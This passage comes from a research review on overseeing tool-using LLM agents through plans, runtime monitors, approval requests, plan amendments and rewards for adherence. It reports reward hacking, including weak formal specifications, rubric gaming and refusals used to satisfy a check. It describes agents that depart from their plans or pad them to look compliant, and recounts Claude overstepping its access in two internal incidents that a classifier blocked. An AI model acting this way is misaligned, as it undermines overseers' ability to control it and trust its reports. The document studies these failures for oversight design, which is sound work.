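Verifying the plan removed few violations, and checking every call removed the rest. Plan verification did little because some plans were only partly verified and the agent could depart from even a good one. Oota and colleagues likewise found that agents often don't carry out the plans in their prompts.

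The zero violation counts are less impressive than they look because the monitor enforced the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A harmful action that no rule covers would not be blocked or counted as a violation.

Soteria had the highest rate of clean successes on all three benchmarks with all four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 88.0% on airline tasks and 90.4% on retail tasks, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. But on 43 longer tasks with files and documents, the share of tasks completed, cleanly or not, fell from 30.2% without safeguards to 18.6% with Soteria for Opus 4.6, and from 16.3% to 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It stayed the same for GPT-5.4 mini and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

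### When a monitor stops good runs

A monitor that checks every call needs rules that ordinary work doesn't break. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by replaying recorded runs through a monitor. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data outside. The monitor raised an alarm on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

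The records caused most of the problem. In these runs, the user sent one message at the start and the agent then worked alone, so nobody could approve anything later. With no approvals in the log, the rules flagged every risky action. Explicit permission came before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where agents talk with customers throughout.

Two banking runs can make the same three calls (read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money) and differ only in whether the payee appears in the account's history. When Kekatos and colleagues narrowed their rule to flag only payments to unknown payees, the false alarm rate for payments fell from 44% to 24%, and the share of successful attacks caught fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but on 700 runs with various models, the change removed 75 false alarms and added none.

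The new rule is less specific than the old one because it also permits payments to known payees. The overseer gained fitness by allowing these payments, which were usually harmless.

Blocking also makes it less clear what counts as a violation. Suppose the agent tries to edit the date module before writing a failing test, and the monitor blocks the edit. The code hasn't changed, but the log contains the attempt. If the monitor evaluates attempts, its verdict of "false" is permanent, and it may block every later edit even after the agent has written the test. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, recommends a gate that checks each request against the actions the agent has completed, with a separate record of attempts for auditors.

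Ferrando also proves that such a gate prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions:

- every action that has an effect passes through the gate;
- the gate handles actions one at a time, so it knows what has already happened;
- it rejects every forbidden action before the action takes effect;
- if the gate rejects an action or fails to reach a verdict, the action doesn't run.

Coding agents easily break the first condition, for example when a test they run contacts a server.

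### Harm within the permitted room

An agent can follow an outline and still make mistakes in whatever the outline leaves open. Each of these systems leaves a different part of the plan open, so each misses a different kind of mistake.

| System | What binds the agent | What stays open | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | The program and its data flows | Which app does each step | A suitable-looking app does the step badly |
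| CaMeL | Every call and branch | The values in each call | The program uses the wrong data |
| CGAP | The requested results and their order | Supporting calls | A call concerns the wrong person or place |
| Soteria | The rules | The steps and their order | The agent does harm that no rule covers |

Peters-Gill and colleagues observed the mistake listed for CaMeL. When a specialist agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The main program had no branch for this, so it carried on with the wrong data, even though the plan permitted every call.

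CGAP has a language model check each result against the request, which should reject a forecast for the wrong city. But the check comes after the call, and Shrestha and colleagues point out that this is too late if the call changes something, such as sending a message to the wrong person. Their checks also can't detect whether an added call is necessary, so a second lookup for Paris would pass as easily as the lookup for Nice.

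Some harm lies entirely in what the agent writes. Kekatos and colleagues ran their five rules on 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of a problem. Most of the unsafe records involved harm such as bad advice or private details in a message, and their sequence of calls looked normal.

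An overseer can limit what an outline leaves open by forbidding every action it doesn't mention. *Agents as Software* recommends this for the agent that leaks a password between reading an email and replying. If the agent may only read and reply, the monitor can flag the leak as an extra action, but it would still miss a password inside the reply. A limit on totals helps when each action is acceptable but there are too many of them. The rules in Xiao and colleagues' system can count calls, so an overseer could cap the number of refunds as well as the size of each one.

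The worst run that the rules permit for the date bug is fairly bad. The agent could write one failing test, rewrite every private function in the date module so that the code passes all the tests but mishandles every date they don't cover, run the suite and finish. It would need no approval, because it changed no public function. But the damage is confined to one module, and a developer who notices it before release can restore the old version. An agent that issues refunds or deletes customer records may leave nothing to restore. An overseer can therefore leave many details open where someone can inspect and undo the result, but should settle the details of irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

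## How should a plan be approved and changed?

To settle irreversible actions in advance, an overseer has to read the agent's plan and approve it. When something happens during the run that the plan didn't allow for, someone has to decide whether the plan may change. A person with limited time usually does both jobs, and experiments suggest that people are not very good at reviewing plans for approval.

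### When a plausible plan is wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a study in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a plan of numbered steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated service, such as a bank or an airline. One group of participants could edit the plan before it ran, a second could approve or correct each action during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

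Every participant worked on the same six tasks, three with a flawed plan from the assistant and three with a correct one. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and the researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Trust counted as matching the plan if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The ranges in the table cover the different groups.

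| Task | Rating of the assistant's plan | Average rating when users could edit | Users whose trust matched the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Participants trusted nearly every plan. In the groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit didn't make people's trust more accurate, and it significantly improved the plan for only one task while making the plans for four others worse.

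The currency task shows why the flaws were hard to see. The plan put the user's two transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The plan covered everything the user asked for, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by remembering how the assistant would carry it out. No participant got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10% and 13% did in the two groups that could edit. On the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, editing reduced the success rate from 95% to 75% among participants who then let the plan run by itself.

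Checking actions during the run helped more on the trip task, where the plan was fine but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't meet the user's conditions. Among participants who checked each action, 22% or 23% got the right result, compared with 3% or 6% of those who didn't. Across all six tasks, though, the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly, ranging from 47% to 56%. Taking part also increased participants' workload and lowered their confidence.

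The model is now very old, and some of the ratings reflect formatting rules specific to this assistant. The participants were also doing assigned tasks, so they had less reason to care whether the alarm was set for the right day. But a better model probably wouldn't make reviewers more alert. Its plans would be wrong less often, and the remaining errors might well be harder to find.

He and colleagues also note that nobody could change the plan once it was running. A participant who noticed halfway through that a currency transaction was missing couldn't add a step for it.

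### How much will a reviewer read?

The plans in that experiment had more than ten steps and sub-steps, even for setting an alarm. One participant called the plan "far, far too detailed in an unnecessary way".

Some professional developers don't read long plans closely either. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, and six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. One read at most a page. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then checked the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later.

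Skimming a plan is reasonable if the developer inspects the resulting code. But one developer barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen the changes in the plan. Since agents often depart from their plans, that developer may have approved code nobody had looked at.

Some errors would also escape a careful reader. In one case, a plan relied on a software component that a network restriction made unusable, and the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. The reviewer needed to know that the agent had assumed there was no such restriction, and more detail about the steps wouldn't have helped.

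Felder and colleagues built a review tool, Waypoint, to address this problem. Its plans list the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, the main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and the sources it couldn't reach. They also state how someone will check each phase of the work. The edit lists and commands stay hidden until the reviewer opens them, so a plan can include the detail the agent needs and still be short for the reviewer.

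In a study, 16 developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan, but took longer to review it. Feeling in control is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch a wrong plan, because many people in the earlier experiment trusted flawed plans.

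*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plans developers store with their code most often contain implementation steps, files and locations, and testing. It recommends these three as a minimum, but leaves open whether having a plan file improves the work. The middle plan for the date-parsing bug covers files and locations, and testing, but leaves the implementation steps to the agent.

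### A few large decisions or many small ones

In deployed systems, people seem to review plans more critically than single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of plans in HULA, another coding system.

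These rates don't show how carefully users read. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them, and a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

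Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Still, the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users avoid the requests altogether. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave the agent even more freedom.

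If attention is scarce, it makes sense to measure how much of it an agent uses. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures based on consequential actions, such as sending a message or paying someone. Let v(τ) be the number of actions in trace τ that need a person's approval. Then, for n tasks:

- human load = the sum of v(τ) over the tasks the agent completes;
- TCR@k = the share of the n tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

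TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes without asking anyone. The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. One asks before every consequential action. The other three track where data came from and ask only when an action would break a security rule, for example because untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

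| Agent | Human load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks data sources | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also hides untrusted text from the planner (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans around the rules (Prudentia) | about 17 | 59.1% |

Part of Prudentia's advantage is that it can ask the user to endorse a whole email instead of approving each action the email calls for. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a consequential action, the user makes one decision instead of ten. That decision gets more attention, but it also covers more actions, and a user who overlooks one bad item lets that action through.

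The measures count approvals on completed tasks as if a person would rightly give them, and the security analysis assumes that a person would stop every harmful action that reached them. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that accuracy. The scores also depend on which actions the rules cover, since an agent with no rules would need no approvals and would score perfectly on human load. The scores are therefore useful for comparing agents under the same rules, but not for deciding what the rules should be.

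### Why plans have to change

Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary errors make it impractical for an overseer to avoid further approvals by approving one plan and never changing it. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The plan names the address to request the data from, but the service has replaced that address with a new one, so the server returns error 410, "Gone". A useful agent would look up the new address and adjust how it reads the data, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request.

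Branches for likely errors would help only to a limited extent, and an attacker who controls the data the agent reads may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

Permissions have the same problem. For example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent has permission to read the code and run tests, but the crash happens only on the live system, where the evidence is in a log file. The agent can't continue until someone gives it permission to read that file.

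Fixed plans perform better in published tests than this argument would suggest, and Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change to the plan or the permissions, so an agent that never changed either could in principle complete 94% of the tasks. Many benchmark tasks take only three or four steps that the agent can work out in advance. This makes AgentDojo a poor guide to how well a fixed plan would work for debugging.

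Revising a plan makes the agent less secure, though. CaMeL and ACE resist planted instructions because they write their plans before reading any outside data. If an error message can change the plan, an attacker can change it by hiding a sentence in one. Xiang and colleagues see no way to avoid this risk while keeping the agent useful, so they focus on telling harmless revisions from malicious ones.

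The paper proposes that a language model judge each revision without seeing the text that prompted it. The model would see a structured record of the task so far and the proposed change to the plan, for example "replace the old billing address with the new one". This would give an attacker much less opportunity to address the judge directly. The paper argues for this design but reports no experiments on it.

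Some malicious revisions would still look sensible. A bug report might tell the agent to download and run a script to reproduce the fault. Because that step is relevant to the task, a judge who saw only the proposed change might well approve it. Xiang and colleagues think such cases may need a person or a company rule, and they point out that human developers make the same mistake.

### A plan that can always be rewritten

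Even without an attacker, an agent that can freely revise its plan can make the plan fit anything it does. In the earlier example, the plan "no network, and a test before any edit" permits 122 of the 1,024 possible traces. If the agent can rewrite the plan before each action, it can add an exception just before using the network. All 1,024 traces then comply with the plan in force at the time, and the restriction falls from 3.1 bits to zero.

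Scientists who preregister their studies face a milder version of this problem. They may depart from the plan, but they are supposed to say so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked whether scientists did so by comparing 27 studies with their plans on six points, such as the sample size and the analysis. The studies came from articles that *Psychological Science* had marked as preregistered between 2015 and 2017.

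| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| No deviations | 2 |
| All deviations disclosed | 1 |
| Some disclosed | 15 |
| None disclosed | 9 |

Nearly all the studies deviated from their plans, and only one of the 25 that deviated disclosed every change. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis, where they occurred in 13 studies. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later applied the same method to 14 autism studies and found that only 28% had kept closely to the plan or reported their changes.

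Most of this was probably not dishonest. When Claesen and colleagues asked the authors, some said they had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and others said they had thought a detail was too trivial to mention. Several considered it standard practice to remove duplicate internet addresses from online data, so they left it out of either the plan or the article. One team disclosed that it had tested 81 children instead of 80. The two groups still disagreed about 8 of the 162 comparisons, mostly over whether a small difference in sample size counted as a deviation.

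Good intentions therefore don't ensure that people report changes, and there is no obvious reason to expect more from agents. The comparison also favoured vague plans, because Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when they had reasonable doubt. An agent could likewise get a good record by writing plans that are hard to compare with what it did.

Unlike a journal's readers, who mostly depend on the scientists' own account, an agent's overseer can have the harness block any step that departs from the plan until the agent has reported the change.

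### Amendments that still bind

An amendment is a recorded change to the plan. Four conditions let an overseer accept amendments without giving up the commitment.

The agent has to record an amendment before taking the step that depends on it, because an amendment written afterwards could simply describe whatever the agent had done. Some systems ask the agent to account for changes later. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) requires the agent to ask the user about an unresolved choice with serious consequences before doing work that depends on it, but the agent reviews its other material adjustments only at the end, before it reports. That final review should make the report more honest, but it comes too late to prevent a harmful step.

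The amendment has to give a reason, preferably one that someone can check. A reviewer can check "The new test fails in the time-zone code, at entry 14 of the log" by looking at entry 14, but "The fix needs it" gives them nothing to check. Claesen and colleagues ask scientists for explanations too, because a reader who knows why a study changed can better judge whether to believe the result.

When a plan changes, the old version has to stay on file. For two of the preregistered studies, Claesen and colleagues couldn't tell what the final plan was, because there were several versions and partial updates. Waypoint avoids this by saving each reviewed version as a read-only file, with the reviewer's comments. Keeping the first version also lets an overseer see when a series of small, reasonable changes has added up to a very different plan.

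The last condition is that someone other than the agent must approve any amendment that widens what the plan permits. Let h be the actions taken so far, and let L_h(p) be the traces that begin with h and that plan p permits. A new plan q needs no approval if

L_h(q) ⊆ L_h(p)

This is the refinement test from earlier, applied partway through a run. The overseer has to review only the amendments that fail it.

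Dropping a duty widens a plan. For example, removing the clause "run the full test suite before finishing" permits runs that skip the suite, which the old plan did not. Postponing a deadline also widens a plan. When a plan is a set of rules, a simple version of the test is that the agent may add rules freely but needs approval to remove or change one. When a plan lists steps and forbids everything else, adding a step also widens it.

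Two incidents inside Anthropic show why widening matters. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. According to Anthropic, the classifier stopped both. Each action served the task, so a check only on whether the agent was still pursuing its goal might have let them through. But a plan that specified the internal drive or read-only access would have ruled them out, and the agent would have had to ask.

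The agent has to ask for amendments more often when the plan is more specific. If each unworkable clause leads to one request, the fifty-clause plan from the earlier example would produce about ten times as many requests as the five-clause one. If reviewers tire of amendments as Anthropic's testers tired of commands, they could review the longer plan less carefully.

### A blocked step

Suppose the agent is working on the date-parsing bug under the middle plan. It has written a failing test, and the test shows that the fault is in the time-zone code. The clause "edit only the date module" now blocks the repair. The agent could propose any of these amendments:

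| Proposed amendment | Does it permit anything new? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Within the date module, change only the function that reads the month | No | The harness records it and the agent continues |
| Also edit the function that looks up time-zone offsets | Yes | The agent waits for approval |
| Edit any file the fix requires | Yes | The overseer should probably refuse, because it leaves almost nothing of the clause |
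| Download a newer time-zone database | Yes | The overseer should check where the suggestion came from |
| Skip the full test suite because it is slow | Yes | The overseer decides whether the time saved is worth the risk |

The agent needs the second. It might read: "Version 2: the agent may also edit the function that looks up time-zone offsets. Reason: the new test fails there (log entry 14). All other clauses stand." A developer can check that in a minute. If the agent edits the time-zone code before recording the amendment, it has broken version 1, even if the developer later approves version 2.

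The reason also gives some protection against planted instructions. If a request to edit the login code cites only a comment in a downloaded file, the overseer should be suspicious. The protection is limited because an attacker may also be able to influence what a test prints.

If nobody is there to answer, version 1 stays in force. The agent can still do everything that version permits, including reading the time-zone code and writing down what is wrong with it. The developer can then approve the repair in the morning. An overseer who can't accept the delay could permit this kind of edit from the start, for example by allowing a change to one private function outside the date module if the failing test points to it, but this makes the original plan less specific.

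The agent could also avoid asking by leaving the time-zone code alone and adding a correction to the date module that cancels the error. This would satisfy all five clauses and probably pass the tests, but any other code that uses the time-zone function would still get wrong answers. The clause suggested earlier, "if the fault is outside the date module, stop and submit a new plan", forbids this workaround, but someone still has to notice if the agent uses it. The overseer can also answer quickly, so that asking delays the work less.

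Under the detailed plan, the same discovery would make most of the plan useless, so the amendment would effectively be a new plan and the reviewer would have to start again. Under the plan to fix the bug with care, the agent wouldn't need an amendment. It would edit the time-zone code without asking, and the overseer might never learn that the fault wasn't where everyone had expected.

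## What happens when agents are rewarded for keeping to their plans?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards whatever earned a high reward. Suppose developers use it to train an agent, and part of the reward is for keeping to a plan the agent wrote itself. The agent can earn that part by carrying out an ambitious plan, but it is usually easier to write one that is hard to break, such as "fix the bug with care".

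### A small model of the incentive

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A clause earns the agent a reward r for being stated, holds with probability p, and costs the agent c if it breaks. By stating the clause, the agent gains on average

r − (1 − p)c

so it should state the clause only if r exceeds (1 − p)c. With p = 0.9 and c = 10, r must exceed 1.

The table applies this to four clauses, with c = 10. The bits measure how much each clause rules out, given what the overseer would otherwise expect the agent to do. The last three columns show the agent's average gain under three ways of rewarding clauses.

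| Clause | Chance it holds | Bits | Nothing for stating it | 1.5 for stating it | 1 per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run fewer than a million commands | 100% | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Use no network | 99% | 0.2 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Write a test before any edit | 90% | 2 | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Change line 212 | 30% | 8 | −7 | −5.5 | +1 |

If the agent earns nothing for stating clauses, it can't do better than an empty plan. If it earns 1.5 for every clause, its best plan includes the useful clauses and as many empty ones as it can think of. It could promise to run fewer than a million commands, then fewer than two million, and collect 1.5 each time. It could also split "use no network" into a separate promise for each hour of the day.

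Rewarding agents for each bit of information in their plans gives them no reason to pad, as long as the overseer measures the whole plan at once so that repeated clauses add nothing. But it also rewards wild guesses. "Change line 212" scores well because it rules out nearly everything the agent might do, even though that includes most ways to fix the bug. A better reward would give credit only for the bad runs that a clause rules out.

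The penalty also affects what the agent does during the run. If departing from an unworkable clause would earn the agent 5 more points for its work but incur a 10-point penalty, the agent scores higher by following the clause and producing worse work. An overseer who penalizes broken clauses heavily should therefore allow sensible amendments with little penalty.

Economic planners faced a similar problem with factory managers. Weitzman (1976) explains in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* that a manager paid for beating a target will try to persuade superiors that output is likely to be small, to get an easier target. A Soviet reform tried to encourage ambitious plans by making the bonus depend on both the target and how far the factory met it.

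Suppose a manager earns 2 for each unit in the target and 1 for each unit beyond it, and loses 4 for each unit short. Raising the target by one unit gains the manager 1 if the factory produces that unit and loses 2 if it doesn't, so the manager should raise the target until the chance of falling short is one in three. This scheme works because a higher target is always more ambitious, but an agent's plan has many clauses, and a longer plan may promise less.

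### Models that learn to write weak specifications

The experiments closest to this model are on formal specifications. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification states what a piece of code must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the code does it. Any code satisfies a specification that permits every result.

*Re:Form* (2025) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs. When the reward depended only on correct syntax and passing the verifier, the specifications passed more often but got steadily weaker. The models left out clauses that the verifier couldn't prove and wrote trivial ones. Adding a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference stopped the decline, though slightly fewer specifications passed.

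A reward of this kind stops encouraging improvement once the model has matched the reference. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that searches a list for a name. The reference specification did not cover the case where the function reports that the name is missing. A model trained with the *Re:Form* reward added a clause covering only the first item in the list, which was enough for full marks.

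SpecRL instead bases the reward on the share of wrong results that a specification rules out. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the researchers run it on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and get 5. They make up wrong results for that list, such as 3, 14 and 100, and add a wrong result for an empty list. A specification that requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in a non-empty list rejects one of these four. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects three.

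Half of the total reward depends on this share, and the model can earn that half only if the specification passes the verifier. A specification that is trivially true earns nothing at all. Huang and colleagues also trained a small model with parts of the reward removed:

- Without the payment for rejecting wrong results, the share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%.
- Without the reward for passing the verifier, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed than before any reinforcement learning.

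These results match both failures in the incentive model. An agent promises too little when it isn't rewarded for ruling things out, and too much when it can be rewarded for promises it hasn't proven. Even with the full reward, only 4.4% of the tested model's attempts passed the verifier, so the experiment is better evidence of how incentives shift behavior than of how to get good specifications.

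This method is harder to apply to an agent's plan, because the program already exists when the model describes it, whereas the agent's run hasn't happened yet. An overseer could collect traces of bad runs, such as one that edited the billing code, and reward the agent for each one its plan rules out. The agent might then learn to exclude those particular runs and little else, so the overseer would have to keep some of the traces out of training.

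### Rewarding compliance with someone else's rules

*AgentLTL* avoids the problem of weak plans because the researchers write the rules. Its rules combine simple checks on tool calls with words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The checks cover which tools the agent called, in what order, how often, and with what arguments and results. One rule might require a citation at some point after every search. A rule can also cover each item of data in the trace, for example by requiring the agent to process every number that a tool returned.

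Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

| What the rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2 |
| Arguments stated in the task are correct | 1.5 |
| The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4 |
| Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3 |
| The number of calls to each tool is correct | 3 |
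| Every argument is exactly right, including calculated ones | 1 |

If a task had one rule of each kind and the agent broke only the rule about the whole sequence, it would score 1 − 4/14.5, or 0.72. An agent that wrote its own rules could raise that score by adding rules it was certain to keep. Ten such rules of weight 3 would raise it to 0.91, even though the agent still broke the same rule.

The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task built from simple arithmetic tools, with up to 50 calls per task. The rules for each task came from the trace of a program that had already solved it. In the "warn" setting, the harness blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it. In the "stop" setting, the harness ends the run if the agent keeps breaking the same rule.

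| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, warn | Compliance, stop | Correct answers, no enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |
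| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, and agents rarely insisted on a blocked call. The share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points on average. Stopping the run gave the lowest compliance for three models, because a stopped agent can't complete the remaining steps.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simpler tasks. Half of its reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from answering correctly, and a quarter from staying close to the reference trace.

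| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, new numbers | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Unfamiliar patterns | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns, renamed tools | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1, so the model was no longer cycling through tools without making progress. The gains on unfamiliar patterns and renamed tools suggest that it learned something general about following a procedure.

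These gains can't all be due to rewarding compliance, since half of the reward was for other things. The rules also came from a correct solution, so an agent that followed them exactly had more or less solved the task, which isn't guaranteed when an agent follows its own plan.

A separate test in the same paper shows how an agent can satisfy a rule by doing less. The rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in something the agent had retrieved. When the researchers told Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the increase came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain nothing to check. Only 3.4% of answers were both correct and supported.

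### Training agents to do what they say

*PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains an agent to follow plans written by a stronger model, so the agent can't lower the standard it is scored against. A judge gives each action 2 points if it follows the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns rewards for its own plans only later, when the judge scores them on whether they would work, how easily the agent can follow them and whether they are in the right format.

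Three models trained this way scored 2.8 to 7.1 points higher than with reinforcement learning without plans. Giving the rewards in stages worked better than giving them all at once (69.6 against 67.3 on average). Rewarding plans that are easy to follow could encourage undemanding ones, though the separate score for whether the plan would work should limit this. The agent revises its plan after every step, so the method trains it to follow the latest version rather than the original.

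In *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026), models split a question into smaller questions before searching for the answer. The reward for following the plan depended on how many words each planned question shared with the model's reasoning at that step. When more overlap always earned a higher reward, one model began copying the plan word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. Qian and colleagues fixed this by giving the full reward for any overlap above 25%.

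With that limit, the reward helped a little. In two small models, removing the reward lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points on questions that needed several searches. But the reward compares the plan with what the model writes about its next step, not with the search it then runs, so a model can repeat a planned question and search for something else.

Several systems reward agreement between an action and the intention the agent states just before it. *Robix* (2025) does this for robots, using another model to judge agreement. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does it for agents that operate phone screens. It uses fixed rules to score agreement from −1 to 1, then converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1. An intention too vague to check gets a neutral score.

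If neutral means the middle of the scale, a vague intention earns 0.5, while a specific one earns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't. A specific intention then earns more on average whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to do what it says. That threshold is much lower than in the earlier example, where the agent needed to be 90% sure to break even on a reward of 1. The phone agent's success on screens with missing or conflicting evidence rose from 13.9% to 80.2%, but its training included several other changes, so this doesn't show how much the consistency reward contributed.

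None of these studies varied how specific the agent's plan was while rewarding the agent for following it. They don't show whether agents trained this way drift towards vague plans, or how large a reward for specificity it would take to prevent this. The results on formal specifications make that drift plausible, but an agent also has to complete its task, and a useful plan may help.

### What adherence shows

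When an agent keeps to a specific plan, the overseer learns that it did what it said, which is useful but doesn't show that the plan was good. In the *AgentLTL* tests, Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure more closely than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but gave less than half as many correct answers. Liu and colleagues likewise found that adherence and success were only loosely related in coding agents.

An agent can also keep to its plan and still do something harmful that the plan allows. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), models earned rewards for writing programs that met a given specification. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number could earn the full reward. The verifier made no mistake, since such a program met the specification.

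A longer list of requirements helps only with what is on the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training it to meet a list of criteria for good answers. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list, but preferred the original when they compared the answers as a whole. Training can improve the listed qualities while making unlisted ones, such as accuracy and relevance, worse. An agent rewarded for following the middle plan for the date bug might similarly satisfy all five clauses but write worse code. *AgentLTL* describes the same limit in its own score, which can't make a harmful procedure safe.

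Adherence also doesn't show that the plan caused the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that explain a manoeuvre before making it. They prove that if the explanation determines the action, the two must be consistent, but a model can also choose its action some other way and produce a matching explanation. If the explanation for a lane change is a fallen tree, one test is to edit the tree out of the image and see whether the car still changes lanes.

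Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with a reward for consistency at each stage, from the camera image to the car's path. It responded to edited scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. An overseer may not care why an agent kept its plan in a single run, but the reason matters more when the overseer uses past adherence to predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation.

The reply to these objections is that when an agent keeps to its plans, a reviewer can catch a bad one before it runs. Suppose an agent plans to delete the old customer table and then import the new one. A reviewer who notices there is no backup can refuse the plan. If the agent usually does what it says, refusing this plan and approving a safer one will probably prevent the loss of data. If the agent often ignores its plans, it might delete the table whichever plan the reviewer approves.

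Rewarding agents for keeping to their plans works only if the plan mentions the dangerous step and the reviewer notices it. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, most people trusted the flawed plans they read. The reward could also make dangerous steps harder to find, because a vague plan such as "update the customer data" is easier to keep to than one that names the table. A reviewer can counter this by refusing any plan that doesn't say which records the agent may delete.
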